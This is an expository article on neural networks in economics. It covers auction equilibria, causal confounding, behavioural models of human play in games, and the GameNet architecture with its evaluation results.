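# Deep neural networks for strategic and economic problems: predicting human play, analysing equilibria and estimating causal effects

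## Three economic questions and the turn to neural networks

Deep neural networks are flexible mathematical functions that a computer fits to examples. They transformed image and speech recognition in the early 2010s, and from about 2016 a few computer scientists and economists began applying them to economic problems. The data in these problems record the choices of people who respond to prices, rules and each other. The work addressed three questions: what people will do in a strategic situation, what they would do if each pursued their own interest without error, and what would happen if somebody changed a price or a policy.

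An auction shows how the questions differ. Suppose a website sells one advertising slot a day. Advertisers submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder gets the slot and pays that bid. The website can also set a reserve price and reject any bid below it. Its owner may want to predict tomorrow's bids, and can check the prediction when they arrive. An auction theorist might instead calculate what the advertisers would bid if each bid as profitably as possible against the others. This calculation uses the rules and the advertisers' preferences, and needs no past bids. An owner considering a $5 reserve every day needs to know how the reserve itself would affect revenue. The three questions are easy to confuse because answering each can produce a figure for tomorrow's revenue.

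### Games, equilibria and mechanisms

Game theory treats the auction as a game in which the advertisers are the players and the bids open to them are their actions. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for a player. Here, the winner's payoff is what the slot is worth to them minus the price. In the example below, two advertisers would each earn $10 from the slot and can bid only $2, $4 or $6, with a coin toss settling ties. Each cell gives the first advertiser's average payoff in dollars, then the second's.

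| | Second bids $2 | Second bids $4 | Second bids $6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bids $2 | 4, 4 | 0, 6 | 0, 4 |
| First bids $4 | 6, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First bids $6 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Such a table is a normal-form game. A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff against a given choice by the other player. The best response to a bid of $2 is $4, and the best response to either $4 or $6 is $6. So $6 each is the only pair of bids from which neither advertiser gains by changing its bid alone, which makes it the Nash equilibrium of this game. Both advertisers would be better off bidding $2, but either could then take the slot by bidding $4. In some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, no fixed pair of actions is stable and players have to randomise, so the general definition uses strategies, which may be probabilities over actions.

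Real advertisers seldom know what a slot is worth to a rival. Each has private information, so a strategy is a rule that sets a bid for each value the advertiser might have. Suppose both values are equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $10, and there is no reserve price. In equilibrium, each advertiser bids half of their value. Against a rival who follows this rule, an advertiser who values the slot at $8 and bids *b* wins with probability *b*/5 and earns 8 − *b* if they win. Their expected profit is the product of the two, which is largest at *b* = 4.

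A mechanism is the set of rules that turns participants' actions into outcomes. *The Positronic Economist* (Thompson, Newman and Leyton-Brown, 2017) separates the mechanism from the setting, which comprises the players, their private information and what they want. Together, the mechanism and the setting make a game. The separation is useful because a seller can change the rules without changing the setting. If the seller in the example adds a $5 reserve price, advertisers with values under $5 drop out, and the advertiser with a value of $8 raises the bid from $4 to about $5.56, because rivals with values just over $5 now bid $5. Average revenue rises from $3.33 to $4.17, even though the slot goes unsold one day in four.

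Real bidders do respond to rules in this way. When Google's advertisers paid their own bids, the bids rose and fell in sawtooth cycles. According to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard's David Parkes on artificial intelligence and economic reasoning*, Google then charged the winner the next-highest bid. Advertisers had less to gain from guessing rivals' bids, and the cycles settled down.

The $4.17 figure depends on advertisers calculating perfectly and expecting their rivals to do the same. Hartford, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Deep Learning for Predicting Human Strategic Behavior*, consider this reasonable for auctions of radio spectrum, where the bidders are large companies that hire consultants, but much less reasonable where people have little time or experience. They point to security systems that worked better once their designers stopped assuming perfectly rational attackers. People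 also depart from equilibrium in a guessing game where everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. In equilibrium everyone picks 0. Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Modeling Human Play in Games*, compares that prediction with the answers of 61,140 *New York Times* readers, which did not match it.

### Networks, training and held-out data

An analyst can predict bids from a record of past auctions without assuming that anyone is rational. The analyst collects facts about each auction, such as the day of the week and the number of bidders, and the resulting bids, then looks for a function that predicts the bids from the facts. Neural networks are one family of such functions. A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, using adjustable weights, and applies a fixed nonlinear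 function to the result. A network with several layers is called "deep".

A loss measures how wrong a prediction is. If the network's output is $6 and the advertiser bid $4, the squared-error loss is (6 − 4)² = 4. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over the examples. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent, takes one example or a handful, computes which small change in each weight would lower the loss on them, makes that change, and repeats. Each step is noisy, but on average the steps move the weights in the right direction. *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics* (Athey, 2019) explains that many quick, noisy steps make more progress than a few exact ones.

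A flexible enough function can overfit, meaning that it reproduces every recorded bid, including chance variation, but predicts new bids poorly. Analysts guard against this by holding some data out of training and measuring the function's error on them.

Mullainathan and Spiess (2017), in *Machine Learning*, predicted the values of American homes from 150 characteristics, using 10,000 homes for training and holding out 41,808. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, accounted for 85.1% of the variation in log value among the training homes and 45.5% among the held-out ones. Ordinary linear regression accounted for 47.3% and 41.7%, respectively. The forest overfitted heavily but was still the better predictor, which only the held-out figures could show.

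The choice of held-out data also determines what a test can show. In Leyton-Brown's version of the problem, a model trains on some games and has to predict the distribution of choices in new games played by people from the same population. A good score is evidence that the model can predict play in new games, but not that it can predict how a different population would play. The general condition, according to Athey, is that inputs and outcomes have the same joint distribution in the test data as in the training data.

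### What a change would cause

A new reserve price breaks that condition. In causal inference, the reserve is called the treatment, the variable whose effect we want to know, and revenue is the outcome. A confounder is a factor that influences both. Suppose the owner has set a $5 reserve mostly on days when demand looked strong, on 80 of 100 busy days and 20 of 100 quiet ones.

| Average revenue | No reserve | $5 reserve |
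|---|---|---|
| Busy days | $7.00 | $6.00 |
| Quiet days | $3.00 | $2.00 |
| All days | $3.80 | $5.20 |

On both busy and quiet days, the reserve costs the owner a dollar, perhaps because some advertisers take their money elsewhere, which the equilibrium calculation left out. Yet days with a reserve brought in $1.40 more on average than days without one, because most of them were busy. Demand is the confounder, so an analyst needs a record of it to compare busy days with busy days and quiet days with quiet days, and will otherwise conclude that the reserve raises revenue.

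Testing on held-out data would not reveal this problem. A random tenth of those 200 days would show the same pattern as the rest, so a model that associates reserves with high revenue would pass the test. Athey gives the example of hotels, which raise their prices as they fill up. A high price is therefore useful for guessing a competitor's occupancy, but it does not follow that a hotel could fill its rooms by raising all its prices by 5 percent. A model with the true causal effect in it would do worse on the held-out data, because it would not use the part of the correlation that comes from demand. It would do better only when the hotel actually changed its prices.

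Estimating the causal effect requires information or assumptions beyond those used for prediction. The owner could set reserves at random for a while, measure the confounders and adjust for them, or find an instrument, a variable that shifts the treatment, affects the outcome only through it and is unrelated to the unobserved confounders. Economists who study auctions can also use the structural approach. They assume that bidders behave as theory prescribes, infer the distribution of bidders' values from the observed bids, and then compute what the same bidders would do under different rules. This approach uses an equilibrium model to answer a causal question, and the accuracy of the answer depends on the behavioural assumption, which is one reason why better predictions of human play matter to people who design auctions.

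Some decisions need little more than a prediction. Athey gives the example of hip replacement, from earlier work by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. A patient who will die within the year should not have the operation, so the surgeon mainly needs a good forecast of mortality. But Athey warns against applying this reasoning too widely, because the people most at risk of a bad outcome are not necessarily those an intervention would help most. Finding the people it would help most is again a causal problem.

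### From 2016 to 2019

The econometrician Halbert White tried to popularise neural networks among economists in the early 1990s, but according to Athey they did not substantially improve performance at the time and never caught on. Their later success with images, speech and language renewed interest, and in the second half of the 2010s attempts to apply them to economic problems came as much from computer science as from economics.

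A group around the computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown at the University of British Columbia worked on all three questions. In a 2016 talk, Leyton-Brown explained how the group came to this work. Mechanism designers must predict how people will act under rules that nobody has tried yet, and the quality of the design depends on the accuracy of the prediction. Models from behavioural economics, built by hand from psychological insights, had improved these predictions, but it was hard to know whether they contained the right features or had the right mathematical form. Deep learning offered a way to search for both automatically. Hartford and colleagues presented the resulting network, GameNet, in 2016. It takes a payoff table and predicts the distribution of human choices.

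The group's work on equilibria used an exact solver, the Positronic Economist, rather than a neural network. A user describes a mechanism and a setting in a language based on Python, the software turns the description into a compact game, and existing algorithms compute its equilibria, either exactly or to about machine precision. Thompson and colleagues chose exactness, observing that researchers in auction theory overwhelmingly prefer it to approximation. Neural methods for finding the equilibria of auctions came later, although poker researchers were already training networks to approximate equilibrium play in 2016 and 2017.

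The group worked with economists on the causal question. Deep IV, which estimates the effect of a change using an instrumental variable, first appeared in a 2016 draft by Hartford, Lewis and colleagues, *Counterfactual Prediction with Deep Instrumental Variables Networks*, and was published as *Deep IV* in 2017. It uses econometric theory to break a causal question into prediction tasks that standard neural networks can handle. In the draft, the researchers described it as one of the first examples of this approach and hoped it would draw more machine-learning researchers to economic problems.

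By then, other groups were training networks to design auctions and to estimate treatment effects from data in which the confounders are measured. Work on human play also continued. *Neural Networks for Predicting Human Interactions in Repeated Games* (2019) found that standard networks predicted people's step-by-step choices in repeated games more accurately than established behavioural models did.

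Economists meanwhile debated what prediction methods were useful for. Athey had addressed the question publicly by January 2016, in a post that Marginal Revolution excerpted in *What will be the impact of machine learning on economics?* (2016). Mullainathan and Spiess gave the fullest early answer in the Journal of Economic Perspectives (2017). They argued that machine learning produces good predictions of an outcome, whereas economists usually want good estimates of the parameters behind it. But they also identified economic tasks that require prediction. One is estimating causal effects, because the first step of the standard instrumental variables method is to predict the treatment from the instrument. They cited the Deep IV draft as extending this idea to neural networks. Another is testing theories, because a flexible model's accuracy gives an idea of how much of the behaviour is predictable,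 and so how much a theory leaves unexplained.

They also showed why a good predictor may reveal little about how the world works. They split their housing data into ten parts and fitted a LASSO, a linear regression that drops most of its variables, to each. Accuracy was nearly the same across the parts, but the variables the LASSO kept were different. When two variables such as the number of rooms and the floor area are closely correlated, either can be used for prediction, and chance decides which one the algorithm keeps. The same caution applies to anyone who hopes to infer a theory of human reasoning from a network's weights.

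Athey was more optimistic and expected machine learning to have a dramatic effect on the field within a short time, but she saw a similar limit. Machine learning does little to settle whether an effect could be learned even from unlimited data, because that depends on assumptions the data usually cannot test. Once those assumptions are made, it helps a great deal with estimation, especially when there are many variables and the shape of the relationship is unknown.

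By 2019 machine learning methods were spreading in empirical economics, though more slowly than in statistics. In *Machine Learning Methods Economists Should Know About*, Athey and Imbens (2019) attributed much of the delay to culture, because economics journals emphasise formal guarantees, such as valid confidence intervals, that many learning algorithms do not naturally supply. They argued that a method that predicts well should not be dismissed just because it lacks these guarantees, and that core graduate courses should teach the new tools. They also argued that algorithms often need careful adaptation to the structure of the economic problem, such as the causal nature of the question or a restriction from theory, for example that demand falls as the price rises.

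## Theories of how people play games

By the time GameNet appeared in 2016, behavioural economists had spent more than twenty years building models by hand to predict how people play games. Like GameNet, these models predict what share of people will choose each action in a game, for example 60% one action and 40% another. Most of this work concerns the simplest case, in which two people choose at the same time, once, with no earlier rounds to learn from.

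The game below, an example from Hartford and colleagues, shows how the models differ. Each player chooses T, M or B, and the table gives a player's own payoffs, which we can take to be in cents. The game is symmetric, so the same table applies to both players.

| Own action | Other plays T | Other plays M | Other plays B |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 10 | 3 | 18 |
| M | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 25 | 15 |

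B pays more than M whatever the other player does, so a rational player never chooses M. If both players know this, they can cross M out, and T then always pays more than B. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore T for both, which earns them 10 cents each. They would earn 15 each if both chose B, and 20 each if both chose M.

### Why equilibrium predicts first-time play poorly

Wright and Leyton-Brown (2010), in *Beyond Equilibrium*, give three reasons why a person might not play an equilibrium strategy. The strategy may be too hard to work out. Someone who can work it out may doubt that the other player can or will. A game may also have several equilibria, making it unclear which one the other player expects. In the example, doubt about the other player is enough to justify departing from equilibrium. T is slightly better than B if the other player chooses T or B, but B is 22 cents better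 if the other player chooses M, so a player who thinks there is more than a 12% chance of M should choose B.

Wright and Leyton-Brown collected 6,974 choices in 75 games from six earlier experiments. In 62 of the games, people took actions to which every equilibrium assigns a probability of zero. Models of play are usually scored by their likelihood, which is the product of the probabilities they gave to the choices people made, so a single choice of this kind gives an equilibrium prediction a score of zero.

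To test equilibrium fairly, Wright and Leyton-Brown added an adjustable probability that a player picks at random. Their larger follow-up, *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013), found that the best-fitting version attributed well over half of the prediction to random choice. But equilibrium did predict play well on one data set whose subjects were senior finance and accounting students. Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt had also published ten games in which people played close to equilibrium, along with small variations on the same games in which they did not.

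### Errors that depend on their cost

People make cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones. Quantal response builds this into the prediction. If u(a) is the payoff a player expects from action a, the player chooses it with probability

P(a) = exp(λ·u(a)) / Σ exp(λ·u(a′)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions a′. The precision λ measures how sensitive the player is to differences in payoff. At λ = 0 every action is equally likely, and as λ grows without limit the player almost always chooses the best response.

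If a player of the example game expects the other to choose at random, the player's expected payoffs are 10.33 for T, 8.33 for M and 16 for B.

| Precision | T | M | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| λ = 0.2 | 21% | 14% | 65% |
| λ = 1 | 0.3% | 0.05% | 99.6% |

Only differences in payoff matter, so adding 100 cents to every entry would not affect the predictions. Multiplying every entry by ten would change them a lot, because it has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten. This sensitivity to scale is awkward in theory, since the units of utility are arbitrary, but it makes sense if people play differently when more money is at stake. Wright and Leyton-Brown converted all payoffs to expected cents before pooling data from different experiments.

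The formula requires a belief about what the other player will choose. In 1995 Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed the quantal response equilibrium, in which each player's choice probabilities are a quantal response to the other's. The players make errors, but their beliefs about each other's choice probabilities are exactly right. With λ = 0.2, both players in the example choose T 48% of the time, M 8% and B 44%.

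### A limited number of steps

Level-k models drop the assumption that players have correct beliefs. A level-0 player does not respond to beliefs about what the other player will do, and most studies assume that level-0 players choose at random. A level-1 player best responds to level 0, a level-2 player best responds to level 1, and so on. In the game of guessing two-thirds of the average, random guesses average 50, so level 1 guesses about 33 and level 2 about 22.

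In the example game, a level 1 player chooses B, which has the highest expected payoff against random play. A level 2 player expects the opponent to choose B, against which T, M and B give payoffs of 18, 0 and 15, and so chooses T. A level 3 player expects T, against which the payoffs are 10, 5 and 8, and also chooses T, as do players at all higher levels. Two steps of reasoning are therefore enough to reach the equilibrium, but a population may contain few people who take both. If a quarter of players are at level 0, half at level 1 and a quarter at level 2, the model predicts 33% T, 8% M and 58% B. In practice, researchers also allow higher-level players some probability of error.

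A level-2 player in this model believes that everybody else is at level 1, even though the population also contains level-0 players. In the cognitive hierarchy model, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong published in 2004, players know the relative proportions of all the levels below their own and best respond to the mixture. In the example, a level-2 player who expects equal numbers of level-0 and level-1 opponents would earn 14.17 on average from T and 15.5 from B, and so plays B instead of T. T becomes the better choice only when level-1 players outnumber level-0 players by about 1.9 to 1. Camerer and colleagues assumed that the levels follow a Poisson distribution, so the only parameter to estimate is the average level τ.

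Quantal cognitive hierarchy keeps these beliefs but replaces the best response with a quantal response. If levels follow a Poisson distribution, the model has only two parameters, λ and τ. Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated λ = 0.20 and τ = 1.12 from their pooled data. With these values, the model makes the following predictions for the example game.

| Level | Share of players | T | M | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
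| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 37% | 21% | 14% | 65% |
| 2 | 20% | 32% | 9% | 59% |
| 3 and above | 10% | 36% | 8% | 56% |
| Everyone | 100% | 29% | 19% | 53% |

The equilibrium action is the second most common choice, far behind the first. Nearly a fifth of players choose M, although no rational player would, and more than half of those who do are at level 0.

### Comparing the models on pooled data

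Before 2010 nobody had compared the predictions of all these models. Wright and Leyton-Brown searched the literature and found that most studies compared a single model with Nash equilibrium, and usually tested it on the same data used to set its parameters. Testing on the training data can mislead even when models have few parameters. In the follow-up, a model's rank on the training data matched its rank on held-out data only 45% of the time. One eight-parameter model ranked fifth on the training data and fourteenth on the held-out data.

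The follow-up pooled ten experiments, with 13,863 choices in 142 games. Wright and Leyton-Brown repeatedly split the games into ten parts, fitted each model to nine and tested its predictions on the tenth. Models with payoff-dependent errors alone predicted best on five of the data sets, and level-k and cognitive hierarchy did so on five others, including the pooled one. Quantal level-k, a five-parameter model that Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson had proposed in 1994, combined both ideas and performed best overall, as it had in the 2010 comparison.

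The fitted parameters of quantal level-k were odd, however. Level-1 players responded to payoffs with a precision of 0.16, but level-2 players apparently believed that this precision was only 0.05. Wright and Leyton-Brown suspected that level-2 players may have expected a mixture of level-1 and level-0 opponents. Quantal level-k, unlike a cognitive hierarchy, does not allow for such a mixture, so the fit would have approximated it by making level-2 players expect very erratic level-1 opponents.

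Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore tested 29 variants. On the average held-out part of the data, the two-parameter quantal cognitive hierarchy model assigned the observed choices a probability about 10^110.5 times as high as random guessing did, compared with 10^108.7 times for the original quantal level-k model. The best variant reached 10^113.5, but it needed seven parameters and its results varied more across data splits. They recommended the two-parameter model.

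These numbers are so large because they are products over about 1,400 choices. Per choice, 10^110.5 is a factor of about 1.2. In a game with three actions, that is like assigning a probability of 40% instead of 33% to the action a person chose. The advantage was modest and there was probably room to improve on it, although some of the remaining uncertainty is variation between people that no model could predict from the payoffs.

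Camerer and colleagues had suggested τ = 1.5 for their model, and other researchers often cited this figure as an established finding, but the pooled data put τ between 0.70 and 0.76. All the games had two players, and 108 of the 142 had exactly three actions per player, so the results provide little evidence about how people choose among hundreds of options.

### Better models of level-0 play

Random choice is a crude description of level-0 players, because someone who does not think about the other player might still look at the payoffs and pick whatever seems attractive, safe or fair. The assumption about level 0 matters at every level, because level 1 responds to level 0 and the higher levels build on both. *Level-0 Models for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2019) tests six simple heuristics for level-0 play. The table shows how each one scores the actions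 in the example game.

| Heuristic | Score for each action | T | M | B | Picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmax | Highest possible payoff | 18 | 20 | 25 | B |
| Maxmin | Lowest possible payoff | 3 | 0 | 8 | B |
| Minimax regret | Most a player could lose by not having chosen the best reply (lower is better) | 22 | 18 | 3 | B |
| Fairness | Smallest possible gap between the two players' payoffs (lower is better) | 0 | 0 | 0 | All three |
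| Welfare | Highest possible total for both players | 26 | 40 | 30 | M |
| Max symmetric | Payoff if both players choose this action | 10 | 20 | 15 | M |

No heuristic singles out the equilibrium action. Three heuristics pick B, which is also the level-1 choice, so an experimenter who sees somebody choose B cannot tell whether that person thought about the opponent. Telling these explanations apart requires many games in which they predict different actions. It also requires a definition of non-strategic behaviour, which matters more when a neural network learns the level-0 behaviour.

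To turn the heuristics into a prediction, Wright and Leyton-Brown gave each one a weight and left some weight for random choice. An action's score is the random weight plus the weights of all the heuristics that recommend it, and its probability is that score divided by the total for all actions. A heuristic that recommends every action in a game is left out, because it doesn't help players choose between them. As an illustration, the weights could be 0.4 for random choice, 0.2 each for maxmax and fairness, and 0.1 each for maxmin and max symmetric. In the example game, fairness recommends every action and so is left out. T then scores 0.4, M scores 0.5 and B scores 0.7, so level-0 players choose them 25%, 31% and 44% of the time.

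Wright and Leyton-Brown tested every combination of the six heuristics. The best combination was maxmax, maxmin, fairness and max symmetric. Adding either or both of the other two improved the fit to the training games but worsened predictions for held-out games. Fairness received by far the largest weight, but max symmetric was the most useful heuristic on its own, probably because fairness applies to fewer games. Of the 142 games, 91 were symmetric, which means that two players who choose the same action always receive the same payoff. Every action in these games can therefore lead to a fair outcome, so the fairness heuristic doesn't distinguish between actions and has no effect.

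The four-heuristic version predicted held-out play much better than random level-0 choice. It improved level-k and cognitive hierarchy more than it improved the quantal model that Wright and Leyton-Brown had used to select it. This suggests that the heuristics capture something about how people play and don't only compensate for a weakness in one model. Taking account of the size of the payoffs, as well as which action ranks first, improved predictions further.

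### How many people play at level 0?

Wright and Leyton-Brown argue that level-0 players are common. Economists have often assumed instead that such players exist only in the minds of others, as a starting point for their reasoning. Wright and Leyton-Brown's median estimate of the share of level-0 players was 32% when level-0 choice was modelled as random, 37% with the four heuristics and 58% once payoff sizes were included. A richer description of level 0 can account for choices that previously looked strategic, so the estimate depends heavily on how the modeller defines level 0, and none of the three figures is a direct count of people who ignored their opponents.

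Experiments that try to observe level-0 thinking more directly have produced conflicting results on whether level-0 guesses are random. Konrad Burchardi and Stefan Penczynski had pairs of teammates send each other written arguments before a guessing game. From these messages they classified between 20% and 42% of players as level 0, and found that level-0 guesses were not uniformly random. Marina Agranov and colleagues instead paid people to choose quickly and revise later, and could not distinguish the early guesses from random ones.

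Another experiment suggests a limit of any model that uses only payoffs. Shaun Hargreaves Heap and colleagues used three games in which all the actions were strategically equivalent, so payoffs gave no reason to favour one over another. The results ruled out level-0 play and the mix of levels both being the same in all three games. This may be because people respond to how a game is presented, which a payoff table leaves out.

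The two-parameter model is still a good summary of how people reason. In *ElementaryNet*, d'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2026) still call such models surprisingly good at predicting behaviour in new games, but they rank GameNet first for accuracy alone. Wright and Leyton-Brown came up with some of their heuristics by introspection about well-known games, whereas GameNet learns its level-0 behaviour from the data.

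## A neural network that predicts human play: GameNet

GameNet takes the same input as the hand-built models, a table of payoffs. If the row player has m actions and the column player has n, the table consists of two m × n matrices, R with the row player's payoffs and C with the column player's. The output is a probability for each of the row player's m actions. Hartford and colleagues wanted a single network to handle games of any size, including sizes absent from the training data.

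### Why an ordinary network fell short

An ordinary feed-forward network takes a fixed-length list of numbers and has separate weights for each position in the list. If the input is a game's payoffs, a 3 × 3 game becomes a list of 18 numbers, and a network built for it cannot accept a 4 × 4 game, which has 32. Hartford and colleagues at first avoided this problem by trying ordinary networks on games of a single size. These networks fitted the training data closely but often predicted held-out play poorly.

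One problem is that the list depends on the order of the actions. Swapping the first two rows of a payoff table doesn't change the game, but it moves the numbers to positions where different weights apply. What the network learns from one ordering may therefore not carry over to another. A 3 × 3 game has 36 possible orderings of its rows and columns, and a 10 × 10 game has about 13 trillion.

Hartford and colleagues therefore shuffled the rows and columns at random on every pass through the training data, which greatly improved the predictions. But Hartford (2021) reports in *Architectures and learning algorithms for data-driven decision making* that the network trained this way still predicted play in 3 × 3 games less accurately than quantal cognitive hierarchy with hand-made heuristics. It still worked for only one size of game.

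### Hidden units that are whole matrices

GameNet makes the order of the actions irrelevant by design, so the network does not have to learn this from shuffled examples. In an ordinary network, each hidden unit is a single number. In GameNet, each is an m × n matrix with one cell for every outcome of the game. If G₁, G₂ and so on are the matrices in the previous layer, then unit i of the next layer is

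Hᵢ = φ(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ·Gⱼ + bᵢ).

Each weight wᵢⱼ is a single number that multiplies a whole matrix, the bias bᵢ is a constant added to every cell, and φ is a nonlinear function applied cell by cell. Suppose a unit in the first layer has a weight of 1 on R, a weight of −1 on C and no bias, and φ turns negative numbers into zero. Each cell then holds how much more the row player earns than the column player in that outcome, or zero if the row player earns less. In the example game from the previous section, this is 18 − 8 = 10 cents when the row player chooses T and the column player chooses B, and zero when both choose T.

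Since one weight covers the whole matrix, every row and column gets the same treatment. If an analyst swaps two rows of the payoff matrices, the same two rows swap in every hidden matrix, and the two predicted probabilities swap at the end. Reordering the column player's actions has no effect on the row player's probabilities. This property is permutation equivariance. If P is a reordering of the rows, Q a reordering of the columns and f the network, then

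f(PRQ, PCQ) = P·f(R, C).

Because its weights are shared, a matrix unit connected to k matrices has only k weights, compared with k·m·n for an ordinary unit. Having fewer weights reduces overfitting, and because their number does not depend on m or n, the same trained network can run on a game of any size.

*Deep Models of Interactions Across Sets* (2018), which Hartford wrote with Devon Graham, Leyton-Brown and Siamak Ravanbakhsh, develops the general theory of such layers. In its layers, each output cell depends on the matching input cell, that cell's row, its column and the whole matrix, with one weight for each. The researchers proved that a layer with any more independent weights would no longer be equivariant, so the design is as flexible as such a layer can be.

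Networks trained to compute equilibria use the same idea. Marris and colleagues, in *Turbocharging Solution Concepts* (2022), extended it to games with more than two players, and *NfgTransformer* (2024) also covers reorderings of the players. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (2026) still uses layers of this general type. *Are Equivariant Equilibrium Approximators Beneficial?* (2023) proves that equilibria are equivariant, meaning that reordering a player's actions in both a game and one of its equilibria gives an equilibrium of the reordered game. Equivariance is an assumption when applied to human play, because people might favour whichever action comes first.

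### Comparing payoffs by pooling

With matrix units alone, each cell depends only on the matching cells in earlier layers, so the hidden layers cannot compare a payoff with the others in its row or column. GameNet solves this with pooling units, which make two extra versions of each matrix. One replaces every entry with the highest entry in its row, and the other replaces it with the highest entry in its column. The next layer receives both versions along with the original. Reordering a row or column does not change its highest entry, so pooling preserves equivariance.

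Here is one pooling step for the row player's payoffs in the example game.

| Row player's action | Payoffs if the other plays T, M, B | After row pooling | After column pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 10, 3, 18 | 18, 18, 18 | 10, 25, 18 |
| M | 5, 20, 0 | 20, 20, 20 | 10, 25, 18 |
| B | 8, 25, 15 | 25, 25, 25 | 10, 25, 18 |

The row-pooled matrix contains the scores for maxmax, the heuristic of choosing the action with the highest possible payoff. Hartford shows how the network can turn these scores into a prediction. A unit in the last hidden layer multiplies the row-pooled matrix by a weight w and gives everything else a weight of zero. GameNet then adds up each row, which gives 54w for T, 60w for M and 75w for B. It converts these totals into probabilities with the softmax function, the exponential formula also used for quantal response. With w = 0.1, the probabilities are 9%, 17% and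 74%. With w = 1, the probability of B is more than 99.9%.

Other heuristics need only small changes. Reversing the sign of the payoffs before pooling picks out the lowest payoff in each row instead of the highest. Subtracting the original payoffs from the column-pooled matrix gives the player's regret in each outcome, which for T is 0, 22 and 0. Pooling these regrets by row then finds the largest regret for each action. Hartford and colleagues also tried other pooling functions, but the maximum gave the best predictions and was necessary for representing known heuristics of this kind.

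The final version of GameNet has two hidden layers of 50 units each. Including those for the pooled matrices, the hidden layers have 7,900 weights and biases, whether the game is 3 × 3 or 30 × 30. GameNet can accept larger games but will not necessarily predict them well. Because it adds up each row, its predictions can become more extreme when the other player has more actions. If the column player in the example had six actions instead of three and the row maxima were the same, the maxmax unit with w = 0.1 would give B a probability of 94% instead of 74%.

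### From features to a prediction

Each final hidden matrix produces one set of probabilities in this way. Hartford and colleagues call these sets features and average them, using non-negative weights that add up to one. This average is GameNet's counterpart to level-0 behaviour. Running the same layers with the players' roles reversed gives a level-0 prediction for the column player.

GameNet can then add steps of reasoning, using what Hartford and colleagues call action response layers. The prediction for a row player at level k is

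yₖ = softmax(λₖ·Vₖ·pₖ).

The belief pₖ is a weighted average of the column player's predicted play at all lower levels. The matrix Vₖ is a weighted average of the final hidden matrices and represents the payoffs as the player perceives them, which can differ from the money at stake. Multiplying Vₖ by pₖ gives the expected payoff of each action, and λₖ is the precision of the player's response to these payoffs. The network's output is an average of the predictions for all levels, weighted by the learned share of players at each level.

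If Vₖ is the original payoff matrix, these layers can reproduce quantal cognitive hierarchy and quantal level-k, so GameNet includes both older models as special cases. The table below continues the example, with maxmax (w = 0.1) as the only feature, level-1 players responding to the original payoffs with λ = 0.2, and half of all players at each level.

| Step | T | M | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0: the maxmax feature | 9% | 17% | 74% |
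| Expected payoff against level 0, in cents | 14.8 | 3.8 | 16.0 |
| Level 1: response to level 0 | 42% | 5% | 54% |
| Final prediction | 25% | 11% | 64% |

These values are learned rather than chosen by hand. Every step is differentiable, so gradient descent can adjust all the weights together, from the first hidden layer to the shares of players at each level.

### How well GameNet predicted play

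Hartford and colleagues pooled data from nine experimental studies in which people chose actions in payoff tables against an unseen opponent and were paid according to the result. They measured a model's error by negative log-likelihood, which takes minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each choice a person made and adds these up, so lower scores are better. A model that gives three actions equal probability scores 1.10 per choice, while one that gives the chosen action 40% scores 0.92.

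They compared GameNet with two versions of quantal cognitive hierarchy. One assumed random level-0 play, and the other, then the most accurate model available, used four hand-made heuristics. Like Wright and Leyton-Brown, they used ten-fold cross-validation, and they repeated it ten times. To limit overfitting, they switched off a random fifth of the units at each training step and penalised large weights.

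Every pooled version of GameNet with at least two hidden layers predicted held-out play better than both older models. In Hartford's later tests, each improvement over the older model with heuristics was statistically significant (p < 0.001). The improvement was considerably larger than the gain from adding heuristics to quantal cognitive hierarchy.

| Version of GameNet | Fit to training data | Predictions of held-out play |
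|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 50 units | Poor | Poor |
| Two layers of 20, 50 or 100 units | Good | Best overall, with little gain beyond 50 units |
| Three layers of 50 or 100 units | Better | Worse than with two layers |
| Two or three layers without pooling | Poor | Very poor |
| Two layers of 50 units, with added steps of reasoning | Better with each step | Worse than without them |

The researchers plotted held-out error on a scale from 940 to 1,040. A difference of 20 means that one model gave the observed choices, taken together, a probability almost 500 million times as high as the other did. Over a thousand choices, that averages out to a probability about 2% higher for each choice. GameNet's lead was statistically clear, but it did not make individual choices easy to predict.

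There are two reasons for caution about these results. First, Hartford and colleagues picked their final network by comparing the same held-out errors that they reported, which tends to make the chosen network look more accurate than it is. This can't explain the whole lead, because the rejected versions with pooling and at least two hidden layers also beat the older models. Second, when Hartford trained and tested GameNet on 3 × 3 games alone, it only matched quantal cognitive hierarchy with heuristics. Hartford suspected that there were too few such games for a flexible model to show its advantage.

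A later test by d'Eon and colleagues deals with the first concern. They used twelve studies with 26,553 choices in 366 games. They chose each network's settings on one set of games, measured its error on another, and repeated this for 50 random divisions of the data. The best GameNet models again predicted far better than quantal cognitive hierarchy with random level-0 play. This time networks with a single hidden layer did best, whereas in 2016 a single layer had done poorly. A second hidden layer may have been unnecessary because d'Eon and colleagues passed the output of the hidden layers to a quantal cognitive hierarchy. They also used more data and a different measure of error, so the best depth for this kind of network remains uncertain.

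### Objections and limits

The conference that accepted Hartford and colleagues' paper published six anonymous reviews of the submitted version. Most were favourable, but several reviewers questioned the design. One saw little difference from a convolutional network, the standard type for images, and another asked what would be left of the new architecture if it did not need pooling or response layers. Hartford and colleagues acknowledge in the published paper that their matrix units perform the same calculation as a convolutional network that looks at one pixel at a time. Looking at several neighbouring cells would make no sense in a payoff table, where the order of the rows is arbitrary. The published results also show that the network does need pooling, at least, because its predictions are very poor without it.

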